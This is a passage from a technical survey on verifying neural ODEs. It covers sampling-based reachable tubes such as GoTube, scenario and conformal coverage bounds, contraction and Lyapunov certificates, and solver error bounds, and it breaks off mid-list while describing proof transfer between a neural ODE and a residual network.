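The larger change is in the Lipschitz bound. GoTube computes the norm of F only at the sampled points themselves, written λₓ for the point x. It then estimates from samples how fast this norm can change between neighbouring points:

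- It draws random pairs of points a and b, computes |λₐ − λ_b| / ‖a − b‖ for each, and records the largest value in every group of m pairs.
- It fits a generalised extreme value distribution, the standard statistical model for maxima, to the recorded values.
- It lowers the fitted curve to allow for sampling error and for a poor fit, and reads off a high quantile, Δλ.

The cap radius r around x is the solution of

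λₓ r + Δλ r² = μm − d(x).

On the right, m is still the largest distance found so far. The draws may now miss the neighbourhood of the maximum, or Δλ may be too small, which makes the caps too big. GoTube sets the probability of avoiding each failure to √(1 − γ), about 97.5% when γ = 0.05, so that the product is 1 − γ.

This weakens the guarantee more than the arithmetic suggests. SLR's λ holds for every point in a cap, so the only randomness is in which points are drawn. GoTube's Δλ describes randomly drawn pairs, and the steepest change may occur in a small region that random pairs seldom hit. The theorem also changed between versions of the paper. In the preprint, Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues state that the tube covers the maximum over the whole initial ball with probability 1 − γ, but in the conference version they define that maximum over a set of m points in the ball. A guarantee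 about m points, however large m is, does not cover the infinitely many trajectories that a reachable tube is supposed to contain.

### What GoTube computed

The main comparison used a workstation with one graphics processor, a one-hour limit per run and μ = 1.1. The other tools were Flow\*, CAPD (a library built on Lohner's method), and two deterministic ellipsoid-based tools, LRT and its successor LRT-NG. The first five systems have short explicit equations. In the last two, a continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN) and a liquid time-constant network (LTC), both relatives of the neural ODE, each balance a pole on a moving cart. The table shows the average volume of the tube's cross-sections, where smaller is tighter.

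| System | GoTube, 99% | LRT-NG | Flow\* | CAPD | LRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brusselator | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Van der Pol | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Robot arm | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | failed |
| Dubins car | 0.026 | 0.131 | 0.045 | 0.118 | 385 |
| Cardiac cell | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
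| Cart-pole, LTC | 4.9 × 10⁻³⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻³³ | failed | failed | failed |
| Cart-pole, CT-RNN | 1.2 × 10⁻³³ | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷ | failed | failed | failed |

GoTube is only competitive on the classical systems. LRT-NG gave a tighter tube for the robot arm, as did three of the four rival methods for the cardiac cell. GoTube is far ahead on the neural systems, though comparing volumes makes the lead look larger than it is. If the system in the last row had ten dimensions, its volume ratio of about three million would correspond to a radius ratio of 4.5.

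The tools' results differ more with longer horizons and larger initial sets. When the horizon for the two cart-pole systems was extended to 10 seconds, from 1 second for the CT-RNN and 0.35 seconds for the LTC, GoTube finished both runs and the four other tools blew up. For the Dubins car, GoTube tracked the system for 40 seconds in a one-hour run with 20,000 samples, while LRT-NG, Flow\* and CAPD blew up at around 20 seconds. On the robot arm, LRT-NG was tighter over the first 3.5 seconds, but GoTube's volume averaged about 60 times smaller over seconds 10 to 40. It was about 230 times smaller over a 2.5-second run with a tenfold larger initial ball.

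The largest system was a trained CT-RNN with 16 states, twice the size of earlier benchmarks of this kind, and none of the other tools could handle it. Lowering μ tightens the tube but increases the run time. On an unstable linear system that a neural controller stabilises, the tightest setting reduced the tube's volume by a factor in the hundreds compared with the loosest, but increased the run time to several hours.

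GoTube sets the tube's radius to μ times the largest distance among its samples, so the tube is close to the sampled trajectories by construction, and a small volume is not evidence that it contains every trajectory. Raising the confidence from 90% to 99% changed the volumes of the five classical systems by at most about 4%. The cart-pole volumes grew more, by about 20% for the CT-RNN and nearly 90% for the LTC. The experiments measure volume, horizon and run time, but not how often a tube missed a trajectory. The guarantee also leaves out the error of the ordinary numerical solver that produces the samples.

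### Covering a chosen share of trajectories

A method needs far fewer samples if it only has to enclose all but a small fraction ε of the trajectories, as measured by a probability distribution over the starting states.

Scenario optimisation does this by counting. Draw N starting states independently from the distribution, simulate each, and count the number k that violate the property. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, state the resulting bound. If

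Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of N, then with confidence 1 − β the true share of violating states is at most ε. The left side is the chance of seeing k violations or fewer if the true share were exactly ε. When k = 0 it is simply (1 − ε)ᴺ, and for ε = β = 0.05 it takes 59 samples. The dimension of the system appears nowhere in the formula, so 59 samples are enough for 2 states or for 2,000. SLR's bound for 20 states at the same confidence was 17 million.

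Split conformal prediction reaches a similar result by ranking simulated trajectories by a score, such as their final distance from the centre's trajectory. If a new trajectory is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that reordering the draws would not change their joint probability, its score is equally likely to have any rank. A ball whose radius is the second-largest of m scores therefore misses a new trajectory with probability 2/(m + 1), averaged over all the draws. Lin and Bansal prove that split conformal prediction reduces to the scenario approach.

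*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), the successor of NNV 2.0, adds a conformal mode. The mode trains a simple model to imitate the network, bounds the imitation error on calibration samples, and enlarges the resulting star set by that bound. For 99.9% coverage with 99.9% confidence, it uses 9,230 calibration samples, the smallest N that satisfies the scenario formula with ε = β = 0.001 and k = 1. On an object detector, a kind of network often too large for sound analysis, NNV3 checked three properties in 111 to 132 seconds each. The bound needs only input–output pairs, so it would also apply to a neural ODE that can be simulated.

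Lin and Bansal's version also allows some samples to fail. They study three cars that must avoid each other, a system with nine state variables, using a neural network that had learned the set of safe starting states. When they allowed no failures, they could certify 99.999% safety, but only for a region of volume 0.56. Allowing some failures enlarged the region to 0.81 and lowered the certified safety to 99.974%. They set β to 10⁻¹⁶, which makes the chance of an unrepresentative sample negligible.

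So β can be made negligible with few extra samples, and the strength of the guarantee depends in practice on ε and the sampling distribution. The certificate does not apply to starting states drawn from a different distribution, which is a problem for adversarial perturbations. The inputs that change a classifier's answer may occupy far less than 0.1% of the perturbation ball, so random sampling will probably miss them, but an attacker searches for them deliberately. A coverage certificate is therefore weak evidence that a classifier keeps the same class under every allowed perturbation.

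### A tube as a monitor

A tube that sometimes misses a trajectory can still be useful if a miss has mild consequences. *TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) uses GoTube in interactive imitation learning to decide when an expert should take over from a novice controller that is practising a task. An earlier method, LazyDAgger, trains a separate classifier to predict when the novice is about to act differently from the expert.

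TubeDAgger instead computes a tube around the expert's trajectories before training begins. The expert takes control when the state's distance from the tube's centre exceeds a set fraction of the tube's radius, and returns control to the novice when the distance falls below a smaller fraction. The novice can act differently from the expert and stay in control as long as it visits familiar states.

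The experiments used simulated robots. Before the novice could solve the task alone, control switched between the novice and the expert 84 times on average for a running "half-cheetah", compared with 536 times with LazyDAgger, and 32 times for an inverted pendulum, compared with 1,426. Final rewards were 10% lower than LazyDAgger's for the half-cheetah, 3% lower for a four-legged "ant" and 8% higher for a double pendulum. The tube is computed once per task, which took between ten minutes and three hours. The method also requires tracking the time elapsed in each run, because the tube's cross-section changes over time.

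Lemmel and colleagues used loose statistical settings. With γ = 0.2, the tubes hold with only 80% probability even in theory. Their text gives μ = 1.1, but their list of settings gives 1.0, and GoTube's theorem requires μ > 1. With μ = 1, the cap around the farthest sample shrinks to nothing. These settings matter little for deciding when to call the expert. If the tube is too narrow, the expert steps in more often than necessary, and the novice learns mostly from the expert's own runs.

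The lack of a joint guarantee over time matters more for another use they propose, which is to compute a second tube for the trained novice and check that it lies inside the expert's. They conclude that the novice is then as safe as the expert with probability p. That conclusion requires the novice's tube to hold at all times jointly with probability p, which a separate guarantee at each time does not provide.

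### Whether this counts as verification

Sayed and colleagues argue that probabilistic tubes suit runtime monitoring and statistical assurance but not safety-critical systems, where "any non-zero probability of missing an unsafe behavior is unacceptable". They are right by the definition of soundness in the first section, since any method that relies on random draws will occasionally declare a false property proved. NNV3 reports the same verdict, UNSAT, whether the reachable set comes from its sound mode or its conformal one, which makes the distinction easy to overlook. Tumlin and colleagues acknowledge that the conformal set may omit some outputs, and they place probabilistic verification between exact methods and testing.

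The argument for sampling is that deterministic methods often return no usable bound. Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples grows rapidly as γ and μ become stricter, and that run time grows exponentially with the dimension, but they argue that over-approximation error is the worse problem in high dimensions. Their experiments support this for the two cart-pole systems at 10 seconds, where every deterministic tool they tested returned an infinite or undefined volume. On the robot arm, however, one of those tools, LRT-NG, still returned finite volumes over 40 seconds. The tools also dated from 2020 or earlier. The deterministic tool DiffReach has since handled a system with 72 states, although many of its long runs blew up too.

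Rejecting any method with a non-zero probability of failure would also rule out methods considered deterministic. The mixed-monotone method in Sayed and colleagues' own toolbox integrates its bounds with an ordinary numerical solver, and any software can have bugs. A failure probability of 10⁻¹⁶ would be negligible in practice, and SLR could reach it with about 12 times as many samples as it needs for 95% confidence. If SLR ran in reasonable time, its result would be close to a proof, because its Lipschitz bounds hold with certainty and only the sampling is random.

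The objection applies more strongly to GoTube and the conformal methods. GoTube's confidence depends on an estimate of how sharply the flow can vary where it has not sampled, and lowering γ does not remove that dependence. Conformal and scenario bounds are rigorous, but they allow a share of trajectories to fail, and in a safety-critical system those trajectories may be the ones that matter.

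## Contraction, Lyapunov and invariance certificates

Every method so far follows the initial set forward in time by enclosing it, sampling it or tracking its boundary. The proofs in this section instead use properties of the vector field itself. If the field brings neighbouring trajectories closer together, or never points out of a region, we can bound every trajectory without computing a flowpipe, often for unlimited time.

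### The logarithmic norm

Unlike a Lipschitz constant, the logarithmic norm distinguishes trajectories that converge from trajectories that separate. For a square matrix A it is

μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1) / h, as h shrinks to 0 from above.

This is the fastest relative rate at which x' = Ax can stretch a vector at any instant. It never exceeds ‖A‖, and it can be negative. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞*, list the formulas for the common norms:

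- **Infinity norm** (the largest component in absolute value): the maximum over rows i of aᵢᵢ + Σ |aᵢⱼ|, summed over j ≠ i.
- **1-norm** (the sum of the absolute components): the same with columns in place of rows.
- **2-norm** (ordinary length): the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2.

The formula for the infinity norm follows from the definition. The infinity norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values, and row i of I + hA has the sum |1 + h aᵢᵢ| + h Σ |aᵢⱼ|. For small h, 1 + h aᵢᵢ is positive, so the sum equals 1 + h(aᵢᵢ + Σ |aᵢⱼ|).

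Suppose μ of the Jacobian ∂f/∂x is at most c throughout a convex region, and two trajectories x and y stay in the region up to time t. Then

‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ e^(ct) ‖x(0) − y(0)‖.

To prove this, let d = x − y. By the mean value theorem, f(x) − f(y) = A d, where A is the average of the Jacobian along the segment from y to x. The region is convex, so it contains the segment. The logarithmic norm of an average is at most the average of the logarithmic norms, so μ(A) ≤ c. After a short time h, the difference is (I + hA) d, up to an error that vanishes faster than h, so its length is at most about (1 + hc)‖d‖. The length thus grows at a relative rate of at most c, and by Gronwall's lemma it grows by at most a factor of e^(ct) over time t. If c is negative, the system is contracting on the region.

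Trajectories in the running example cannot leave [−0.6, 0.6], because the velocity is −0.537 at 0.6 and +0.537 at −0.6. The derivative of −tanh(x) is −(1 − tanh²(x)), which is at most −0.71 on this interval, so the width of the initial set shrinks from 0.2 to at most 0.2 × e^(−0.71), or 0.098, at t = 1. The true width is 0.082. The trajectory from the centre of the initial set ends at 0.191, so every final state lies in [0.141, 0.240], which proves x(1) > 0.1 without splitting.

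The contraction rate depends on the region. By t = 0.5 the trajectory from 0.6 has fallen to 0.377, and between 0 and 0.377 the slope of −tanh is at most −0.87. Using −0.71 for the first half and −0.87 for the second gives a width of 0.091. Over the whole line, the slope approaches zero far from the origin, so the best constant is c = 0, which shows only that distances between trajectories never grow.

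### Choosing the norm

The rotation x1' = x2, x2' = −x1 has a logarithmic norm of 0 in the 2-norm, so Euclidean distances between trajectories never grow. In the infinity norm, its logarithmic norm is 1, which allows the same 535-fold growth per revolution as the mixed-monotone box. A ball in the infinity norm is a box, and for linear systems the mixed-monotone box shrinks exactly when this logarithmic norm is negative.

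Some systems are contracting only in a weighted norm. *Learning Neural Contracting Dynamics* (Jaffe, Davydov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example x1' = −x1 + 4x2, x2' = −x2. Every trajectory converges to zero, but the logarithmic norm in the 2-norm is 1. Multiplying the second coordinate by 4 before measuring distances reduces the coefficient 4 to 1 and the logarithmic norm to −0.5. In the original units, the distance between two trajectories is then at most 4 e^(−0.5t) times its initial value. A constant factor greater than 1 is unavoidable, because two trajectories can be 1.56 times as far apart at t = 1 as they were at the start.

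Every stable linear system contracts at some positive rate in some weighted 2-norm, but not always in a weighted 1- or infinity norm. Kuang and Lin prove that for a two-state linear system with complex eigenvalues α ± βi, distances can be non-increasing in a weighted 1- or infinity norm only if |β| ≤ −α. For example, a rotation with damping 0.5 has eigenvalues −0.5 ± i, so it converges, and it contracts at rate 0.5 in the unweighted 2-norm, but it does not contract in any weighted infinity norm. The 1- and infinity norms are still easier to check, because they need only column or row sums, whereas the 2-norm needs eigenvalues.

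### Bounding the Jacobian of a network

The bound can be worked out by hand for a small network such as x1' = −x1 + tanh(x2), x2' = −x2 + tanh(x1). The Jacobian has −1 on the diagonal and entries between 0 and 1 elsewhere, so its logarithmic norm in the infinity norm is at most 0, and the distance between two trajectories never grows in that norm. The Lipschitz constant, 2, gives a weaker bound, under which distances could grow by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4 per unit of time.

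For larger networks, *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (Davydov, 2025) computes interval bounds on the Jacobian. The Jacobian of a feedforward network is a product of its weight matrices, with a diagonal matrix of activation slopes between each consecutive pair. Layer-by-layer bounds on the neurons' inputs over a box give a range for each slope, and interval multiplication gives a range for each entry of the Jacobian. The infinity-norm formula needs only the upper end of each diagonal range and the largest absolute value in each off-diagonal range.

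Davydov's own test uses a metric, a matrix M(x) that sets the unit of length in each direction and can vary with the state. A second network supplies M(x). The contraction condition requires that a symmetric matrix built from M, the Jacobian and the rate of change of M have no positive eigenvalue anywhere in the box. Davydov replaces this matrix with a constant matrix G, made of upper bounds on its diagonal entries and the largest absolute values of its other entries over the box, and checks that G has no positive eigenvalue. This discards the signs of the off-diagonal entries, so the test can reject a system that does contract. When a box fails, the method can cut it into 2ⁿ smaller ones and try again.

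Davydov trained a controller and a metric for an inverted pendulum, starting from a small rectangle of states and enlarging it whenever the training loss reached zero. The final certificate covers angles up to 160 degrees on either side of upright and angular velocities up to 5.33.

This does not bound every trajectory that starts in the rectangle. A pendulum at the largest angle that is still swinging outwards leaves the rectangle, and the bounds on the Jacobian do not apply outside it. They do apply along every trajectory that starts in a smaller set, such as a ball in the learned metric that is centred on the upright position and fits inside the rectangle. Distances to the upright position never grow in this metric, so trajectories cannot leave the ball. For a claim up to a fixed time T, a rough tube from the Picard test can serve as the region instead.

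### Lyapunov functions and forward invariance

A Lyapunov function V measures how far a state is from a known resting point. It is zero there and positive elsewhere, and it decreases along every trajectory:

V' = ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 away from the resting point.

For the running example, V = x² works, because V' = −2x tanh(x).

Proving safety does not require proving convergence. A set is forward invariant if no trajectory that starts in it ever leaves. If such a set contains the initial set and lies inside the safe set, the system is safe for all time. By Nagumo's theorem, a set is forward invariant if the vector field never points outwards on its boundary. For a sublevel set {V ≤ c}, this means V' ≤ 0 wherever V = c. Checking only the boundary avoids the neighbourhood of the equilibrium, where V' approaches zero and even slightly loose bounds make the proof fail.

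However, no invariant set can prove x(1) > 0.1 in the running example. The trajectories eventually fall below 0.1, so any invariant set that contains [0.4, 0.6] also contains states below 0.1. Proving a property that holds only for a limited time requires a contraction rate or a flowpipe.

The condition V' ≤ 0 involves the network but no integration, so ordinary network verifiers can check it. One way is to cover the boundary with small boxes and bound V' over each with a tool such as CROWN. Another is to evaluate V' on a grid of points and use a Lipschitz constant. If V' is −m at a point and changes by at most K per unit of distance, it stays negative within a distance of m/K. Unlike the random samples of the previous section, a grid fine enough for these neighborhoods to cover the boundary proves the condition.

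In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi and Li (2024) use the verifier during training. Their method optimises the certified bounds directly and splits boxes of states where the bounds are too loose. The final verification reuses the smaller boxes. They report faster verification and larger certified regions than earlier methods, which trained on counterexamples.

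### FI-ODE

In *FI-ODE*, Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) train a neural ODE to keep a chosen set invariant and then prove that it does. Their vector field is f(η, x), where η is the state and x is an input that stays fixed during integration, such as a robot's physical parameters or the image to classify. The uncertainty is in x, so it affects the vector field, not the initial state.

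To allow for every perturbation of x up to size ε, they ask for a margin on the boundary of the set:

V' ≤ −ε L_V L_f.

L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V, and L_f is the Lipschitz constant of f with respect to x. A perturbation of size ε changes f by at most ε L_f, so it changes V' by at most the margin.

The training loss is the average, over sampled states, of

max{0, V' + κ(V)},

where κ sets the required speed of descent. It is zero wherever V already falls fast enough, and computing it requires no ODE solver. The sampling gradually concentrates on the states that the certificate depends on.

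Zero loss at the samples does not guarantee anything about the states between them, so certification is a separate step. For control problems, V = ηᵀPη with a trained matrix P. The method places a grid of spacing r over the state space and keeps the grid points where V is close to c. The thresholds for keeping a point guarantee that every boundary state is within r/2 of a kept point along every axis. CROWN then bounds V' on the box around each kept point.

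The control experiment used a Segway with three states, known equations and a neural controller. Each physical parameter could be off by 2%. Huang and colleagues searched for the worst parameters and 1,000 bad starting states, and counted how often the Segway stayed in the set.

| Controller | Stayed in set, nominal parameters | Stayed in set, worst parameters | Proof, nominal | Proof, perturbed |
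|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust linear controller | 96.2% | 92.8% | no | no |
| Standard training | 58.0% | 50.4% | no | no |
| Basic Lyapunov training | 90.2% | 52.6% | no | no |
| + boundary sampling | 100% | 68.9% | yes | no |
| + adversarial training | 100% | 97.8% | yes | no |
| + both | 100% | 100% | yes | yes |

The proof took 3.1 seconds for nominal parameters but 3,285 seconds for perturbed ones, because the grid must then cover the parameters as well as the states.

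For classification into n classes, the state is a list of n probabilities η_1, …, η_n, all equal to 1/n at the start. For an image of class y, V = 1 − (η_y − max_{i≠y} η_i), so on the boundary V = 1, class y ties with the most probable other class. The starting state is such a tie, so a strictly negative V' on the boundary moves the state into the correct region and keeps it there. A final layer replaces the network's output with the nearest vector that keeps the probabilities non-negative and their sum equal to 1. The grid consists of boundary points whose probabilities are multiples of 1/N. The network uses orthogonal weight matrices, which keep its Lipschitz constant at 1.

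On MNIST, FI-ODE's certified accuracy (the share of test images that it classifies correctly and proves safe from perturbation) was 95.75% for ε = 0.1 and 81.65% for ε = 0.2. An earlier method for a related model, whose output solves a fixed-point equation, reached 83.09% and 50.56%. A more computationally intensive method for the same kind of model reached 99% at ε = 0.1 but was evaluated on only 100 images.

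On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of size 0.141, FI-ODE classified 78.34% of clean images and 67.45% of attacked images correctly, and certified 42.27%. Without Lyapunov training, the certified share was 16.81%. Lyapunov training with a limited Lipschitz constant raised it to 41.43%, so concentrating the samples on the important states added less than one point, though it also raised clean accuracy by about five points. A variant with that sampling but no limit on the Lipschitz constant classified 74.81% of attacked images correctly and certified none. This gap between attacked accuracy and certified share could mean that the bounds were loose or that the attacks were weak, since gradient-based attacks can fail to find adversarial examples for stabilised models.

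The size of the grid is the main limitation. With N = 20, the grid had 367,000 points and certified no CIFAR-10 images. With N = 40, it had 41 million points and certified 33.46% of images using Lipschitz constants and 42.27% using CROWN, which took 86 times as long as the Lipschitz method. With 100 classes, the grid would have far more points.

### Invariant polytopes

Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, avoid the grid by checking whole faces at once. They start from a test that uses the embedding system to certify that no trajectory leaves a box. The test takes one evaluation of the embedding vector field.

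Many mechanical systems have no invariant box. Let x1 be a position, x2 a velocity and u a force, with x1' = x2 and x2' = u. At the corner (1, 1) of a box the position is increasing whatever the force, so the trajectory leaves. Cutting off the dangerous corners solves the problem. Take u = −2x1 − 3x2 and require x1, x2 and x1 + x2 all to lie in [−1, 1]. On each of the upper faces, the constrained quantity does not increase:

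- Where x1 = 1, the limit on the sum forces x2 ≤ 0, so x1' ≤ 0.
- Where x2 = 1, x1 is at least −1, so x2' = −2x1 − 3 ≤ −1.
- Where x1 + x2 = 1, the sum changes at the rate −2(x1 + x2) = −2.

The lower faces follow by symmetry, so this hexagon is invariant. The method treats the three quantities as the coordinates of a larger system, in which the hexagon is part of a box. It tightens each face using the fact that the third coordinate is the sum of the other two. A loss term penalises any face that moves outwards, so the certificate is built during training.

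On the same Segway problem, with the same 2% uncertainty, Harapanahalli and Coogan's method trained in 11.4 seconds after 139 seconds of setup, compared with 2,758 seconds for FI-ODE. Their certified set was about 100 times smaller in volume than FI-ODE's, or nearly five times narrower along each axis. They suspect this is because FI-ODE can reshape its set during training, while theirs has a fixed shape.

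The method scaled to a line of 28 vehicles with 56 states, where a grid would be infeasible. Training took 1,040 seconds and setup took 478. The problem suited the method, however, because all vehicles share one small controller that reads only a few neighbouring states. A fully learned vector field would need network bounds for every component of f on every face.

### Stable by construction

Some architectures satisfy the condition for every possible setting of their weights, so no check after training is needed. In the infinity norm and the 1-norm, Kuang and Lin give a complete description. A Lipschitz vector field never lets distances grow if and only if it has the form

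f(x) = −γx + φ(x),

where the Lipschitz constant of φ is at most γ. In one direction, the decay term lowers the logarithmic norm by γ and φ raises it by at most γ. In the other, choose γ at least as large as the strongest damping in the Jacobian of f. Adding γx then makes the diagonal non-negative, and for such matrices the logarithmic norm equals the ordinary norm. The running example has this form with γ = 1, since −tanh(x) = −x + (x − tanh(x)) and the slope of x − tanh(x) lies between 0 and 1. A designer can therefore train any network φ, compute a bound on its Lipschitz constant, and use the bound as γ.

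Beik-Mohammadi, Hauberg and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Contractive Dynamical Systems*, work in the 2-norm. Their network outputs a Jacobian of the form −(JᵀJ + εI), which is always negative definite, and a line integral turns it into a vector field. This Jacobian is symmetric, so the field can only flow downhill on a convex function and cannot rotate, as Jaffe and colleagues point out. Their own design, ELCD, writes

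f(x) = A(x)(x − x*), with A = −PₛᵀPₛ + (Pₐ − Pₐᵀ) − αI,

where Pₛ and Pₐ are networks and x* is the resting point. The middle term produces rotation without changing the distance to x*, and the other terms shrink that distance at a rate of at least α. A converse theorem then gives a metric in which any two trajectories converge. ELCD had the lowest error on all eight test sets, which included handwritten curves and chains of pendulums, although on the 16-state pendulum its margin was only 0.44 to 0.45.

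A design by Manek and Kolter from 2019 trains an ordinary network f₀ together with a Lyapunov function V and corrects f₀ only where V does not fall fast enough:

f = f₀ − ∇V · max(0, ∇V·f₀ + αV) / ‖∇V‖².

With f₀ = x, V = x² and α = 1, the correction changes the unstable system x' = x into x' = −x/2, for which V' = −V.

### What one resting point rules out

Strict contraction on the whole state space sends every trajectory to the same equilibrium, so the model cannot have two stable states, a cycle or chaos. In a classifier, a flow that pulls an image and its perturbed copy together also pulls together images of different classes. *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (2025) notes that classifiers trained without a constraint are expansive, and calls the trade-off between accuracy and stability inevitable. FI-ODE avoids this by giving each image its own vector field.

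A change of coordinates relaxes the restriction. A smooth invertible map preserves contraction under a correspondingly transformed metric, so a model can contract in a learned latent space and follow more complicated paths in the original one. Weighted norms correspond to linear maps. Jaffe and colleagues keep the latent space at full dimension. Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues use a smaller one, which makes training with little data work better, but the guarantee then holds only on the surface that the decoder can produce. Jaffe and colleagues show trajectories diverging off this surface. Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues first project the starting state onto the surface, but this finite movement need not be contracting. Neither version allows a second equilibrium, because an invertible map cannot turn one point into two.

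Two stable states require a local certificate. Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, explain what goes wrong with a global one. A region of attraction is the set of states that converge to a given resting point. Trajectories on its edge run along the edge, so a Lyapunov function whose level set matches the edge has V' = 0 there. Manek and Kolter's correction forces V' ≤ −αV everywhere, which bends the arrows across the edge. Harting and colleagues instead impose

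V' = −φ(x)(1 − V²), with φ positive away from the resting point.

The decay vanishes at V = 1, and {V < 1} is exactly the model's region of attraction. A proof also shows that the design can approximate any sufficiently smooth system with an exponentially stable equilibrium, provided that its three component networks are expressive enough. That expressiveness remains unproved for two of them.

They tested it on three two-state systems. On a time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator, the median relative error of its trajectories was 0.078, against 0.653 for the globally stable model. On a model of two connected power generators, the globally stable model had the lower error, 0.002 against 0.014, because a small change to the vector field makes that system globally stable. About 3% of the test states inside the learned region for the generators do not converge under the real system. The certificate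 is exact for the model but does not cover the gap between the model and the real system, which contraction can help to bound.

Jaffe and colleagues suggest transverse contraction for repeating cycles, but ELCD does not yet include it. Transverse contraction compares trajectories only across the direction of motion.

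## The exact flow and the numerical solver

Flowpipes, Lyapunov functions and contraction rates establish properties of the exact solution of x' = f(x, t). The deployed model instead returns the output of a numerical solver, which takes finite steps and rounds numbers, so a property proved for the exact solution can be false for the program that runs.

In the running example, one Euler step of length 1 maps x to x − tanh(x). This map is increasing and sends 0.4 to 0.020 and 0.6 to 0.063, so its outputs from [0.4, 0.6] fill [0.020, 0.063]. The exact flow gives [0.151, 0.232]. The property "x(1) is at least 0.1" therefore holds for the flow but fails for every Euler output.

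A more accurate solver reduces the difference from the exact flow but does not eliminate it. One step of the classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which combines four evaluations of f, maps 0.4 to 0.153 and 0.6 to 0.235. Four Euler steps use the same number of evaluations and map 0.4 to 0.131. Both solvers satisfy the property. But the Runge–Kutta output 0.235 lies above every exact final state, so a proof that the exact x(1) stays below 0.233 would not apply to the Runge–Kutta solver.

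To account for the mismatch between the exact flow and the numerical solver, a verifier can analyse the solver instead of the flow, analyse the flow and add a bound on the solver's error, or compute a set that contains the difference between the two models and use it to transfer a proof from either model to the other.

### Verifying the solver itself

A fixed-step solver performs a finite sequence of operations. Zeqiri and colleagues note that each step only adds up weighted evaluations of the network, so the usual layer-by-layer bounds apply. *Neural Integration of Continuous Dynamics* (2019) expresses fixed-step Runge–Kutta methods as neural networks. Verifying the solver's output instead of the exact flow removes the need to bound solver error.

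The unrolled network is deep, and each layer can loosen the bounds. If f has two hidden layers, ten fourth-order Runge–Kutta steps contain 40 copies of f and so 80 hidden layers. Plain interval arithmetic gives [−0.137, 0.220] for the single Euler step, against a true range of [0.020, 0.063], so a useful verifier has to track how the two appearances of x depend on each other. Xie and Alanwar use polynomial zonotopes to track this dependence through Runge–Kutta steps.

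The proof also covers only one solver and one step length, so a model that is later run with a finer solver is unverified. An adaptive solver has no fixed chain of steps to unroll, and Zeqiri and colleagues built a framework called GAINS for this case.

### Bounding the solver's error

An Euler step of length h leaves out the term (h²/2) x'', and x'' equals f'(x) f(x) when f does not depend on time. Over N steps of length 1/N, these local errors add up, and the flow may amplify the early ones. Sander, Ablin and Peyré, in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, give the resulting bound on the distance between the solver and the flow:

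‖xₙ − x(n/N)‖ ≤ C (e^L − 1) / (2NL).

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of f, and C is the largest size of x'' along the trajectory.

In the running example L = 1 and C = 0.382, so the error bound is 0.328/N. For ten steps the bound is 0.033, while the true error from the starting point 0.4 is 0.007. The exact flow ends at 0.151 or higher, so the ten-step solver ends above 0.117 and therefore satisfies the property. The bound proves the property only for solvers with at least seven steps, although the two-step Euler solver also satisfies it, with a lowest output of 0.107.

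The factor (e^L − 1)/L covers the worst case, in which trajectories separate as fast as L allows. In the running example they converge, and an Euler step of length at most 1 never increases an existing error. The total error is then at most the sum of the local errors, 0.191/N, so four steps are enough for the proof.

Runge–Kutta methods need a different remainder. Bouissou, Mimram and Chapoutot (2013), in *Computing Flowpipe of Nonlinear Hybrid Systems with Numerical Methods*, start from the fact that a method of order p agrees with the exact solution's Taylor expansion up to the power hᵖ. The error of one step is therefore

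(hᵖ⁺¹ / (p+1)!) × (x⁽ᵖ⁺¹⁾(ξ) − φ⁽ᵖ⁺¹⁾(η)),

where φ is the solver's own formula as a function of the step length, and ξ and η are unknown times within the step. To bound the first derivative, *Control of nonlinear switched systems based on validated simulation* (2016) uses the Picard test to find a region that contains the exact solution throughout the step. Both works use affine arithmetic, which represents sets as zonotopes.

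Halving the step of a fourth-order method divides the total error over a fixed time span by about 16, compared with 2 for Euler's method. These ratios hold only once the step is short enough for the derivatives to stay moderate. For neural ODEs solved with the midpoint method, *Numerical and statistical analysis of NeuralODE with Runge-Kutta time integration* (2025) bounds the one-step error in the derivative of the flow map. Every term in the bound contains h³, where h is the step size, but also the sizes of the network's first and second derivatives, which are large for steep networks.

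A validated Runge–Kutta tool can cover both the exact flow and the numerical solver in one run. At each step, it applies the solver's formula to the current set and adds an interval that bounds the error. If it widens that interval to include zero at every step, each new set contains both the exact states and the states the solver would produce, so one safe verdict applies to both. The tool must use the same formula and step lengths as the deployed model.

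### Transferring a proof between the two models

Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, compare a neural ODE at time 1 with a residual network that has a single block, y = u + f(u). The network is one Euler step of length 1. Taylor's theorem relates the two outputs for the same input u:

Φ(1, u) = u + f(u) + ½ f'(x\*) f(x\*),

where Φ(1, u) is the exact state at time 1 and x\* is some state on the trajectory from u. Nobody knows which state that is, so the method allows for all of them. To verify the neural ODE, it proceeds as follows:

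1. Enclose the reachable tube of the neural ODE from time 0 to time 1.
2. Enclose every value of ½ f'(x) f(x) over that tube. This is the error set.
3. Enclose the output set of the residual network.
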